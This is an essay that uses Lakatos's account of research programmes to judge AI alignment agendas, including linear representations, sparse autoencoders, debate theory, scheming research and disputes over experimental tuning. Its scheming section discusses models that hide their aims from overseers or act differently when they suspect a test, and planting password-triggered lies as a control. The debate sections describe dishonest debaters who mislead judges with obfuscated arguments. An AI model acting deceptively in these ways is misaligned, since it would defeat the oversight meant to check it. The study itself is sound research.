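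Csordás and colleagues may already have found a counterexample. The recurrent network they studied, an older design than today's language models, encodes a word's position as distance from the centre, in concentric layers like an onion's. That distance therefore cannot also represent strength. A defender can reply that other designs may work differently, which is consistent with the core because universality is only in the belt.

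Part of the dispute comes from people using one name for several claims. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some that way. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can always save the weak version by saying that a feature that doesn't fit wasn't one of the "some". They propose testing one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset.

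| Version | What would count against it | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| All features are single directions | A feature that needs two dimensions | Very probably false |
| Features add and scale, whatever their dimension | A feature that changes meaning as it gets stronger | Kept by Olah after the dispute |
| Some features are single directions | Almost nothing | Well supported |
| This feature is linear in this model, layer and data | A failed linear probe | Varies from case to case |

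The proposal by Lee and colleagues leads to good experiments, but it leaves no general claim to serve as a hard core. Merullo and colleagues offer a better replacement for the weak version. They found that a relation is linear when its pairs often occur together in the training text, as with country and capital, but not when they do so less often, as with company and chief executive. Researchers can use this rule to predict which other relations will be linear before looking inside the model.

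*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) identifies another way the claim can shift. A steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, is a different mathematical object from a probe, which reads a property from that activity. Researchers who cite successful steering to defend a claim about reading are therefore defending a different claim.

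Most researchers who use the hypothesis do not test it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the largest group of papers assume it to justify a linear tool, which is how Lakatos said members of a research programme treat its hard core. The hypothesis also guides further work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, even if all of them are linear and a linear function can read each one. Researchers would still have to observe that real networks do this.

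### Sharkey's Kuhnian reading

*Zoom In* compared interpretability to what Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose researchers have not yet agreed on what to study or how to judge results. A 2024 post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, makes a similar complaint and recalls a thought experiment in which researchers try to understand a microprocessor by disabling parts of it but learn little about how it is organised.

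Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience. It includes the idea that networks represent things and the practice of damaging part of a network to see what that part does. In his view, the paradigm's first wave studied neurons from about 2012 to 2021 and ended in a crisis over neurons with several meanings. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition and sparse autoencoders. He thinks it entered a crisis in 2025 because nobody can say exactly what a feature is, larger autoencoders break features into smaller ones, and results on practical tasks are mixed.

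A Lakatosian would instead describe neurons with several meanings as an anomaly and superposition as a change to the protective belt. The change implied that something like a sparse autoencoder should find directions that people can interpret. Sparse autoencoders did find them, so this step was progressive. The strong version also seems to imply that a large enough autoencoder will settle on one true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in small artificial models. That counts against the strong version whether or not anyone in the field feels there is a crisis.

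The two readings also lead to different verdicts on Sharkey's proposal. He suggests splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations, into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. On this view the fundamental units are mechanisms, and features are only the properties of the input that activate them. Sharkey is leaving the programme if its hard core is "features are the fundamental unit", but repairing it if the core is the broader idea that a network breaks down into parts people can understand. Adam Shai, replying to the post, showed that much of Sharkey's argument still reads well with "activation" in place of "parameter". Sharkey answered that he had not called his approach a new paradigm, and that it was bound to resemble the work whose problems it was meant to solve.

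A defender can use this ambiguity by describing the programme broadly when a narrow claim fails, and narrowly when claiming credit for a success. Sharkey says that even the parent field, computational neuroscience, has not made a huge amount of progress, while Doerig and colleagues call their large part of it highly progressive. Kuhn's scheme helps us notice when people have begun to argue over basic definitions. It is less useful for judging a rebuttal, because researchers can become discontented with a good programme and remain content with a bad one. Sharkey doubts that the question of paradigms much affects what researchers should do.

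### Debate

The hard core of debate is the claim that honest arguments are easier to defend than dishonest ones when the judge is weaker than the debaters. The rules of the debate, the training of the debaters and the choice of judge belong to the protective belt, because proponents can change any of them without giving up the claim.

The claim is about skilled debaters, so after any failure a defender can say that these debaters were not skilled enough. A good account of what would make researchers abandon the agenda has to rule out this excuse. Researchers could train both debaters further and measure the judge's accuracy at each stage. If the claim is right, accuracy should rise as the debaters improve. If accuracy falls, the added skill is helping the dishonest debater more than the honest one, and the defender can no longer blame the failure on a lack of skill.

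A dishonest debater might also give an argument so long that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Proponents could reply that debate is meant for other questions. Until they can say in advance which questions those are, that reply has the same weakness as the claim that "some features are directions".

### Scheming

Scheming research examines AI systems that hide their aims from the people overseeing them. Its central claim is that training can produce such systems. One clear case would establish this, but no number of honest models could refute it, because the claim is only about what is possible. Evidence could refute more specific claims, such as that scheming becomes more common as models become more capable, or that it survives training meant to remove it.

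*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory, and that research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes. An anecdote about a striking sequence of signs means little unless we know how many meaningless sequences the ape also produced. The lack of theory matters most for Lakatos's test, because without a theory of when scheming should appear, researchers have little basis for predictions.

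A related worry is that someone who believes a model is scheming can explain its good behaviour as pretence. If a scheming model would be just as likely as an honest one to pass all of 1,000 tests, then by Bayes's theorem, passing them does not change the odds that the model is scheming. Someone who already believed it was scheming can go on believing so, but cannot cite the tests as support.

Researchers can reasonably reply that a system that only pretends to be aligned must behave differently at some point, or it would pose no danger. Evaluators can compare how often it misbehaves when its instructions suggest a test and when they suggest real use. They may not be able to classify any single answer, but a difference in the rates would be evidence of pretence. As a positive control, they can also train a model to have a hidden aim and check that their methods find it. Researchers can avoid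 attributing human traits to the model by reporting both results as facts about its behaviour, without saying what it wants.

This reply works only if the researchers also accept the opposite result. If the rates are the same, and they then say that the model must have recognised both situations as tests, they are doing what astronomers did when they kept claiming that the matter near the Sun was even harder to see. It may still be sensible to guard against scheming, because precautions can be worthwhile when the danger is only possible. But that argument rests on the size of the harm and doesn't show that the research is progressive.

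### Can a method have a hard core?

The hard core of an agenda built around a method is usually the claim that this way of working will achieve more than the alternatives. The neuroconnectionists make a similar claim about the best way to understand the brain. The method itself has no hard core, because it is a tool. Just as the failed searches for Vulcan did not refute the telescope, failed uses of a sparse autoencoder can show that it is less useful, but not that it is false.

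*Zoom In* offered its three claims both as facts about networks and as advice on how to study them, and the advice can be useful even if the claims are false. Smith argued that sparse autoencoders could be useful even if the strong version was false. He later wrote that he should have called that version wrong outright, and that people still found autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for today's language models, but argues that partial successes justify continuing to use linear methods.

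For a method, the closest equivalent to predicting a novel fact is succeeding at a task that nobody used to design or tune it, and doing better than a baseline that received as much care. Finding a previously unknown flaw in a model would count if other people then confirmed it by other means. An interesting picture of a network's internals would not count, because there is no way for it to fail. A method is degenerating when its supporters keep narrowing the list of tasks it is supposed to be good for, or choose tasks that have no baseline.

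This standard is stricter than Lakatos's in one way, since an engineer can drop a tool without waiting for a better theory.

Many alignment agendas include both a theory and a method, so their defenders can answer almost any failure of one by appealing to the other. If the method loses to a baseline, they can say that it helps us understand how networks work. That may be true, but they should then say what it will show next. If the theory fails, they can say that the method is useful anyway. That may also be true, but they should then accept being judged by the baseline.

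## Is the agenda following a plan or repairing its last failure?

Researchers can solve one problem after another and still get no closer to their original goal. Lakatos made this charge against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Carnap needed an inductive logic for this, and building one raised sub-problems. He solved some, and others led to further sub-problems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the complaint, Carnap started with an exciting question about real science and finished with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

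Lakatos made the charge in *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978), first published in 1968. He began the essay by warning that people in a busy programme tend to stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved. He did not mind if they solved a different problem, provided it was more interesting. If it was less interesting, he called the change degenerating, and in the worst case people work on "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

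Groves (2016) rejects the charge in *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*. A paper about urns is not in itself a bad sign. Newton's single point-like planet was no more realistic, but each of his later changes brought the model closer to the real solar system. A simplified problem is a reasonable place to start if researchers have some way to get from it back to the original problem.

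Lakatos's complaint about Carnap's programme could not rest on failed predictions, because the programme was never meant to predict observations. The complaint is therefore useful for agendas that mostly prove theorems or build tools. To apply it to a sequence of papers, a reader can check whether the problem that each paper solves appears in the earlier ones. Researchers with a good positive heuristic should have named many of their difficulties in advance, as Newton did. A solution is probably ad hoc in Zahar's third sense (ad hoc₃) if the central claim gives no reason to prefer it and it fits badly with the rest of the programme. The reader can also check whether the paper reports progress on the original aim or only a better score on a scale that people invented for the method.

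### Sparse autoencoders

If only a few of the features that a network holds in superposition are present at once, a wider network might be able to separate them. The 2022 paper that demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks suggested looking for this larger set of directions, and in 2023 teams led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken did so in small language models. These first dictionaries, as the sets of features that SAEs learn are often called, were therefore clearly part of a plan.

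Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic design. One half of the SAE turns the model's activity *z* into a long list of feature strengths, and the other half uses the list to build a copy, *ẑ*. Training tries to minimise

|*z* − *ẑ*|² + *α* × (sum of the feature strengths).

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second keeps most of the strengths at zero, and *α* sets its weight. Superposition calls for a small *number* of active features, but this formula penalises their total strength, which is much easier to train with. That substitution caused much of the later trouble.

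The first problem, unused features, had another cause. In the basic design, a feature that is inactive on every example gets no correction from training, so it stays unused. When Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on one of its Claude models in 2024, about 65% of them were never active on a large sample of text. Researchers have dealt with this by restarting unused features, or by training them to reconstruct what the other features missed.

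The second problem, shrinkage, follows directly from the formula. Suppose a single feature is present with true strength *s*, and the SAE reports strength *h*. Training minimises (*s* − *h*)² + *αh*, which is smallest when

*h* = *s* − *α*/2.

With *α* at 0.4, the SAE reports a feature of strength 1 as 0.8, and it misses a feature of strength 0.2 or less altogether. Three designs from 2024 address this:

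- **Gated SAEs** use one calculation to decide which features are active and another to measure their strength, and apply the penalty only to the first.
- **TopK SAEs** have no penalty. They keep the *k* strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** give each feature its own threshold, below which its strength counts as zero, and penalise the number of active features directly.

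David Chanin and colleagues described the third problem, feature absorption, the same year. They found SAE features that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" but stayed inactive on particular words, such as "short". Suppose the model represents "short" as two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. An SAE that uses a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2*α*. If it instead learns one combined direction for "short", it reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2*α*, about 1.41*α*. The reduction is larger if the penalty counts active features, because the count falls from two to one. The designs that fixed shrinkage therefore do not remove the incentive for absorption.

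Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs, which contain a series of dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. The smallest dictionary has to copy the model's activations reasonably well by itself. It has too few features to give every word its own, so training tends to keep general features such as "starts with S" intact. This reduces absorption but makes the full SAE's copy slightly less accurate.

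| Step | Ad hoc₃? | New consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionaries | No, the work on superposition suggested them | People could interpret many of the directions |
| Reviving unused features | No, though the central claim does not suggest it either | Much larger dictionaries became practical |
| Gated | No, a feature's strength is part of the theory | About half as many active features for an equally good copy |
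| TopK | No, it limits the number of features, as the theory implies | Copying errors fall predictably as dictionaries grow |
| JumpReLU | No, for the same reason | Better copies with the same number of active features |
| Matryoshka | Partly, it adds the assumption that features range from general to specific | General features should appear in the smallest dictionaries |

In 2025, some researchers switched from copying a model's activity to imitating what part of the model computes. Anthropic used these imitations, called transcoders, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. The change follows from the founding claim that features form circuits, and it returns to the original aim of explaining how a network produces its output. Sharkey's proposal to split up the weights could count as a repair or as a new programme, depending on how one states the programme's hard core.

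A critic can argue that most of this sequence is like Carnap's urn. Unused features and shrinkage are problems with SAEs, and nobody would have found them by asking what a language model is doing. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants of the basic design and explain that SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with. Researchers therefore often use what the survey calls structural metrics, which measure how good the copy is and how few features are active. Training already rewards both, so a new design can improve every such score without anyone learning more about the model.

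A defender can reply that researchers knew from the start that penalising total strength was only a substitute for penalising the number of active features. Statisticians had long used the same penalty in the lasso, whose full name has included "shrinkage" since 1996. On this view, the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs completed work that the first SAEs had left unfinished.

Ordinary engineering also consists largely of repairs. Early telescopes surrounded bright objects with coloured fringes, a problem caused by the lenses themselves, and eighteenth-century makers reduced it by combining two kinds of glass. Few people would call that repair degenerating, but astronomers used telescopes to see the sky and could tell that the new ones showed it better.

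The work on absorption comes closest to this standard. Chanin and colleagues checked the features against the first letter of each word, which they knew independently, and found a fault that the structural metrics had missed. The fault also matters for the original aim, because a feature that seemed to detect deception could miss particular kinds of it in the same way. The three designs that fixed shrinkage also followed a plan, but the evidence for them came mainly from the quality of the copies, and results on practical tasks have been mixed.

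### Debate theory

Debate theorists left a clearer record of what they expected to go wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018) on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They supported it with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however many steps it takes.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

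Bob has to know at every round which half is wrong, and the theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and listed reasons debate might fail in practice. Human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and real debaters would not play perfectly. If the question was about a random process, Alice could also choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the result was extremely unlikely.

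In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious case of imperfect play, the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an example in which Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but to say which range she is wrong about he has to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. For debaters with limited computing power, the central claim was therefore false under the 2018 rules. Its defenders had to change the rules and have done so twice.

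| Protocol | What the theorem assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | Unlimited debaters who play perfectly, and an efficient judge | Debate can settle any question in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | The honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, and can predict their judgements | The honest debater has the advantage even over an unlimited opponent, and people judge a number of steps that does not grow with the argument |
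| Prover–estimator (2025) | An honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument; each claim splits into a small, fixed number of subclaims | An honest prover can earn a set reward, and some estimator with comparable computing power can keep a dishonest one below it on average |

### Writing out the whole argument

In the main version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step, and people judge only that step. Bob can find the flaw because he can see every step. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*.

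*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also dealt with the problem of chance from the 2018 list. Alice states a probability for each uncertain step, and each debater supplies a random number. The two numbers together determine the outcome, so Alice can no longer choose it. For example, she might say there is a 3/4 chance that people will find a serious flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw.

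This version requires that small changes in people's judgements not add up to a large change in the final answer. A number *K* measures how much they can add up, and the number of judgements needed grows as *K*². Even with *K* at 1, the protocol as printed requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The authors also checked a version of this theorem, with different constants, in the proof language Lean.

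None of this was ad hoc₃. The work solved problems from the 2018 list by making honesty easier for the debaters, as the central claim requires. The new consequence was that the amount of human judgement need not grow with the length of the argument. But the hope of settling arguments too long for anyone to write out was given up, and recovering some of these was listed as an open problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 that this mattered because an AI system may reach its answer by a short route, while a version of the reasoning that people could judge would be far too long to produce.

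### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim and earns a reward if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose that one of five subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, so Bob gives each a probability of 0.8. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's probability is off by only 0.2. After another round like this one, it would be off by only 0.04.

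The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him, because constructing him requires already having the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training produces something similar. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the number of subclaims has to stay small.

Alice's argument must also be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof with 100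 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 100, so the same 1% chance per step could be enough to invalidate it. This protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will therefore lose, even though her answer is true.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, and three of its authors fixed it by changing the definition of stability. Stability can therefore look like an exception made to save the theorem. Mathematicians often repair results in this way. In his earlier work on mathematics, Lakatos discussed the rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals two. A picture frame breaks the rule, so mathematicians restricted it to solids without holes. He saw that if people keep adding such restrictions, a theorem can become empty, covering only the solids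 that obey it.

The definition of stability does not mention who wins the debate, so stability is not an empty condition of this kind. It also matches a quantity that mathematicians already used to study other problems. The 2018 paper had also suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument depends on many pieces of weak evidence. In prover–estimator debate, the opponent states the confidence instead, but the idea is close enough that the change does not look ad hoc₃.

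It also has a new, testable consequence. According to the theorem, if training fails because the AI systems cannot find stable arguments that they can answer, the prover's average reward should fall below a known threshold. Developers could therefore use the reward to check whether training had worked. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed how to design such training as an open question, and most experiments with debate judges have used looser rules.

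### Has debate theory drifted from its aim?

The case for a plan is stronger here than for SAEs. The 2018 paper named the general difficulties, the 2023 paper solved some of them and identified what remained, and the 2025 paper worked on part of that. The theorists also had a principled reason to use two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that many classical results about checking a single, untrusted prover require an exact mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for human judgement. The 2018 theorem, which uses two debaters, does not require one. *How to Avoid Debate* now looks for a way to use a single prover. If that works widely enough, competition between debaters will be only one way of checking an AI system's answers, and perhaps not the best.

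The case for drift is that the theorems may concern the wrong idealised situation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the theory usually starts from a class of hard problems and assumes that the AI system can solve them. In practice, a system that seems to solve such problems has probably learned something about the cases it meets, so the paper argues for putting learning at the centre of the theory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can answer honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that they should not.

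The most serious gap concerns the first worry on the 2018 list, that judges may believe whatever they want to hear. The 2023 paper allowed for judgements that vary at random, but left judges who are reliably wrong about some questions as an open problem. Two years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still hoped that future protocols would reduce the problem of systematic human error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the formal work on debate defines what is correct by people's judgements, so within these theorems the judge cannot be wrong. Its own approach, for conversations between a person and a single AI system, allows for mistakes. But its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and someone has to supply both rates for each use.

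## When is it fair to reply that the experiment was badly run?

Machine learning experiments are harder to check than mathematical proofs because their results depend on many choices that aren't part of the central claim, such as how fast the model learns, how many examples it sees at a time and when training stops. Ten such settings with three reasonable values each make 59,049 combinations. If a team tries 20 of them, a defender of the method can always say that the right one was among the rest. A critic may need weeks of computing to answer that reply, which takes only a minute to write.

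Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers become committed to one kind of model, such as neural networks. When it fails, they may adjust its settings or blame a lack of data or computing power, much as scientists in Lakatos's account blame an auxiliary hypothesis. Dotan and Milli don't measure how often this happens. They also argue that the success of neural networks in a 2012 image-recognition contest led researchers to test models mainly where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where neural networks do best. So researchers were partly right to blame a lack of data and computing power, but the field also changed its tests in a way that favoured neural networks.

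### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but Weber doubted that their detectors were good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins thought the dispute was circular, because a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and the physicists disagreed about whether there were waves to detect. In *Changing Order* (1985) he called this the experimenter's regress. It doesn't arise when everyone can recognise success, as with a new type of laser whose builders Collins had also studied. Nobody argued about whether a laser worked once it could burn through things.

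One way to settle such a dispute is calibration, which means feeding the instrument a known signal. Weber's critics gave the cylinders small electrical pushes and found that their way of processing the data detected these better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape. Collins concluded that calibration only moves the argument to whether the test signal is realistic. The philosopher Allan Franklin answered that the critics had also processed their own data in Weber's way and still found nothing. I think Franklin has the stronger argument, since the critics had tested Weber's excuse directly.

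The same approach works for the lie-detecting probe. Before looking for natural deception, the team can train a model to give false answers whenever a certain password appears, and check that its set-up detects these lies. Suppose a sound set-up would pass this positive control 95% of the time and a faulty one 20%. If the team first gave its set-up a 0.6 probability of being sound, a pass raises that to 0.88. By Strevens's formula, a later failure would then lower the probability of the central claim from 0.5 to 0.11, compared with 0.29 without the control. A defender could still reply, much as Weber did, that natural lies look different from planted ones, but the pass rules out the objection that the set-up couldn't have detected any lies.

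### The Sobral plates

Einstein's theory predicted that starlight would bend by 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and a calculation based on Newton's theory gave half that. British astronomers tested this during the 1919 eclipse by photographing stars from the island of Príncipe and from Sobral in Brazil, where they had two telescopes. The smaller Sobral telescope gave 1.98 arcseconds and Príncipe gave 1.61. The larger Sobral telescope gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers gave it little weight.

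Before anyone had measured any bending, the observers at Sobral already doubted that the larger telescope's plates would be of much use, so they couldn't have known which theory the complaint would help. They had developed some of the plates within a day of the eclipse and seen that the stars were out of focus, which they blamed on the Sun's heat distorting the mirror. The smaller telescope, at the same site on the same day, had produced sharp images.

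The fault could also explain the size of the error. A change of focus can alter a photograph's scale, and a change of scale looks much like a bending of light. If the astronomers assumed that the images had blurred without changing scale, the same plates gave about 1.5 arcseconds. In 1979 a team at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the plates with modern equipment and got 1.55, with an uncertainty of about 0.34.

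A critic can fairly point out that the Príncipe plates were poor too. Clouds left only two usable ones, with five stars on each, and the astronomers kept them. Even without Príncipe, the best evidence favoured Einstein.

### How much tuning is fair?

In machine learning, the most common version of the complaint is that the critics tuned the method too little. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed a way to check this. Researchers usually try several settings and report only the best score. Dodge and colleagues wanted them to report the best score to expect after any given number of tries.

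Suppose a team has tried *B* randomly chosen settings, with scores *v*₁ to *v*_B from worst to best. The chance that *n* random draws from these all score *v*ᵢ or less is (*i*/*B*)ⁿ if no scores are tied. The expected best score after *n* tries is therefore the sum, over all the scores, of

*v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ].

Suppose a probe scores 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80% under five settings, and a baseline scores 74, 75, 75, 76 and 77% under five settings of its own.

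| Tries for each method | Probe's expected best | Baseline's expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 77.0% |

When the probe and the baseline each get one tuning try, the baseline wins, and the probe's defender would be right to say that more tuning would reverse the result. But if the defender gives the probe five tries and the baseline only one, the probe appears to lead by 3.1 points, when its lead would be 1.9 if both had five. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or less computing.

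Giving each method an equal number of tries is not always fair, because one method may need ten times the resources per try or start with settings that other people have spent years improving. The winning settings still need a fresh test.

The eclipse and the tuning problem suggest that an alignment rebuttal is fairer if someone named the fault beforehand, if fixing it helped on new tasks, and if the rival method got the same care.

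### Was PPO badly tuned?

Preference training with a reward model, which is fitted to raters' choices between pairs of answers, has usually relied on an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In 2023, Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the system directly on those choices and needs no separate reward model. DPO is simpler, and it soon produced many of the best results on academic tests.

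Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO could do much better than those tests suggested. They named three fixes:

- rescaling PPO's measure of how much better each answer did than expected
- using more answers in each training step
- letting the reference model, a copy that stops the system from drifting too far, slowly follow the system as it learns

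They added the fixes one at a time. A separate reward model scored the dialogue, and a coding problem counted as solved if one of five attempts passed its tests.

| | Dialogue score | Introductory coding problems | Competition coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO without the fixes | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + rescaling | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger steps | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
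| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – |
| DPO repeated on new answers | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |

The coding results are good evidence for the complaint about tuning. Without the fixes, PPO made the model worse and lost to DPO, but with them it clearly beat DPO. On dialogue, PPO was ahead of both versions of DPO before any of the fixes, which together added only 0.012. So these three faults can't explain why PPO had lost to DPO on tasks like this one. The reward in the coding tasks also came from running the programs, so those results show that PPO is good at optimising a reliable reward, but they are weaker evidence about learning from human preferences.

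Rescaling and larger steps were already common in other reinforcement learning work, and OpenAI researchers had used a moving reference model in 2022, so the faults were not made up to defend PPO. But Xu and colleagues measured each fix's effect on the same tasks that supplied most of their final results. The nearest thing to a fresh test was a set of safety questions, which was not part of the step-by-step comparison. With Llama 2 as the starting model, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% for DPO and 99.9% for repeated DPO. PPO's answers were considerably more helpful than those from either version of DPO.

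Xu and colleagues also tried to improve DPO by further training its starting model, removing confusing pairs from its data, and repeating it on newly generated answers. This raised its safety rate from 55.4% to 99.9%, although its answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. But they don't report in the main text how many settings they tried for each method. On a harder set of coding problems, the starting model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%, while DPO solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code. A defender of DPO could reasonably ask whether that run had gone wrong.

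Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from DPO. Suppose a model can give three answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can still fully meet DPO's training goal, because that answer never appears in the data. PPO's goal rules this out by penalising departures from the reference model. This argument holds whatever the settings, so its support for PPO doesn't depend on better tuning.

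Hamish Ivison and colleagues later compared the two methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data made more difference than the choice of algorithm, with gains of up to 8% on some tasks. So the defenders of PPO were right that it had been underrated, but its advantage was much smaller than the coding results suggest.

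### Did AxBench test the wrong features?

Researchers can steer a model by strengthening one of its features, for example to make it mention baseball whatever it is asked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts per layer, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gave every answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking the model to mention the concept averaged 0.894, while steering with SAEs averaged 0.165. Even a very simple method, which uses the difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept, averaged 0.239.

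Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. They also let the SAE use labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, but the result, 0.157, was no better. Before any defender did, these critics attributed the SAEs' poor results partly to bad labels, since an automatic system had written the descriptions of what each feature meant.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the choice of features. A feature may respond strongly when the model reads about a subject and still do little to make the model write about it, which would explain why better detection hadn't led to better steering. Their test of a feature is to strengthen it while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and see whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. They then discard features with a low score. These are the results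 for the larger Gemma model:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking the model | 1.075 | 1.072 |

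Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it came before they filtered anything. At layer 31 the score rose by 0.330, and 0.247 of that was the difference between their unfiltered result and the one Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable AI judge may explain this difference. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model.

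Arad and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the methods. If their judge gives higher scores than the original paper's judge, the competing methods would have scored higher under it too, and the SAE's narrow lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 might disappear. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features survived filtering, while the competing methods were tested on all 500.

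The filter probably does help. In a separate test, discarding low-scoring features roughly doubled how often the model produced the intended words, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. At layer 20 of AxBench, the filter accounts for most of the gain. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that choosing features by a different measure improved SAE steering in all three models it tried, but it compared each SAE only with its own score before the selection. Choosing the best features is still difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that replacing half of the top-ranked features with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved the results.

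Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the complaint about labels more directly. They labelled each SAE feature with the tag that users had given to the posts where it was active on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as the published LoRA score on several of the forums, but not as well as asking the model. Adding the filter from Arad and colleagues gave only a modest further gain. This suggests that Wu and colleagues were closer to the truth in blaming bad labels than the defenders were in their first explanation.

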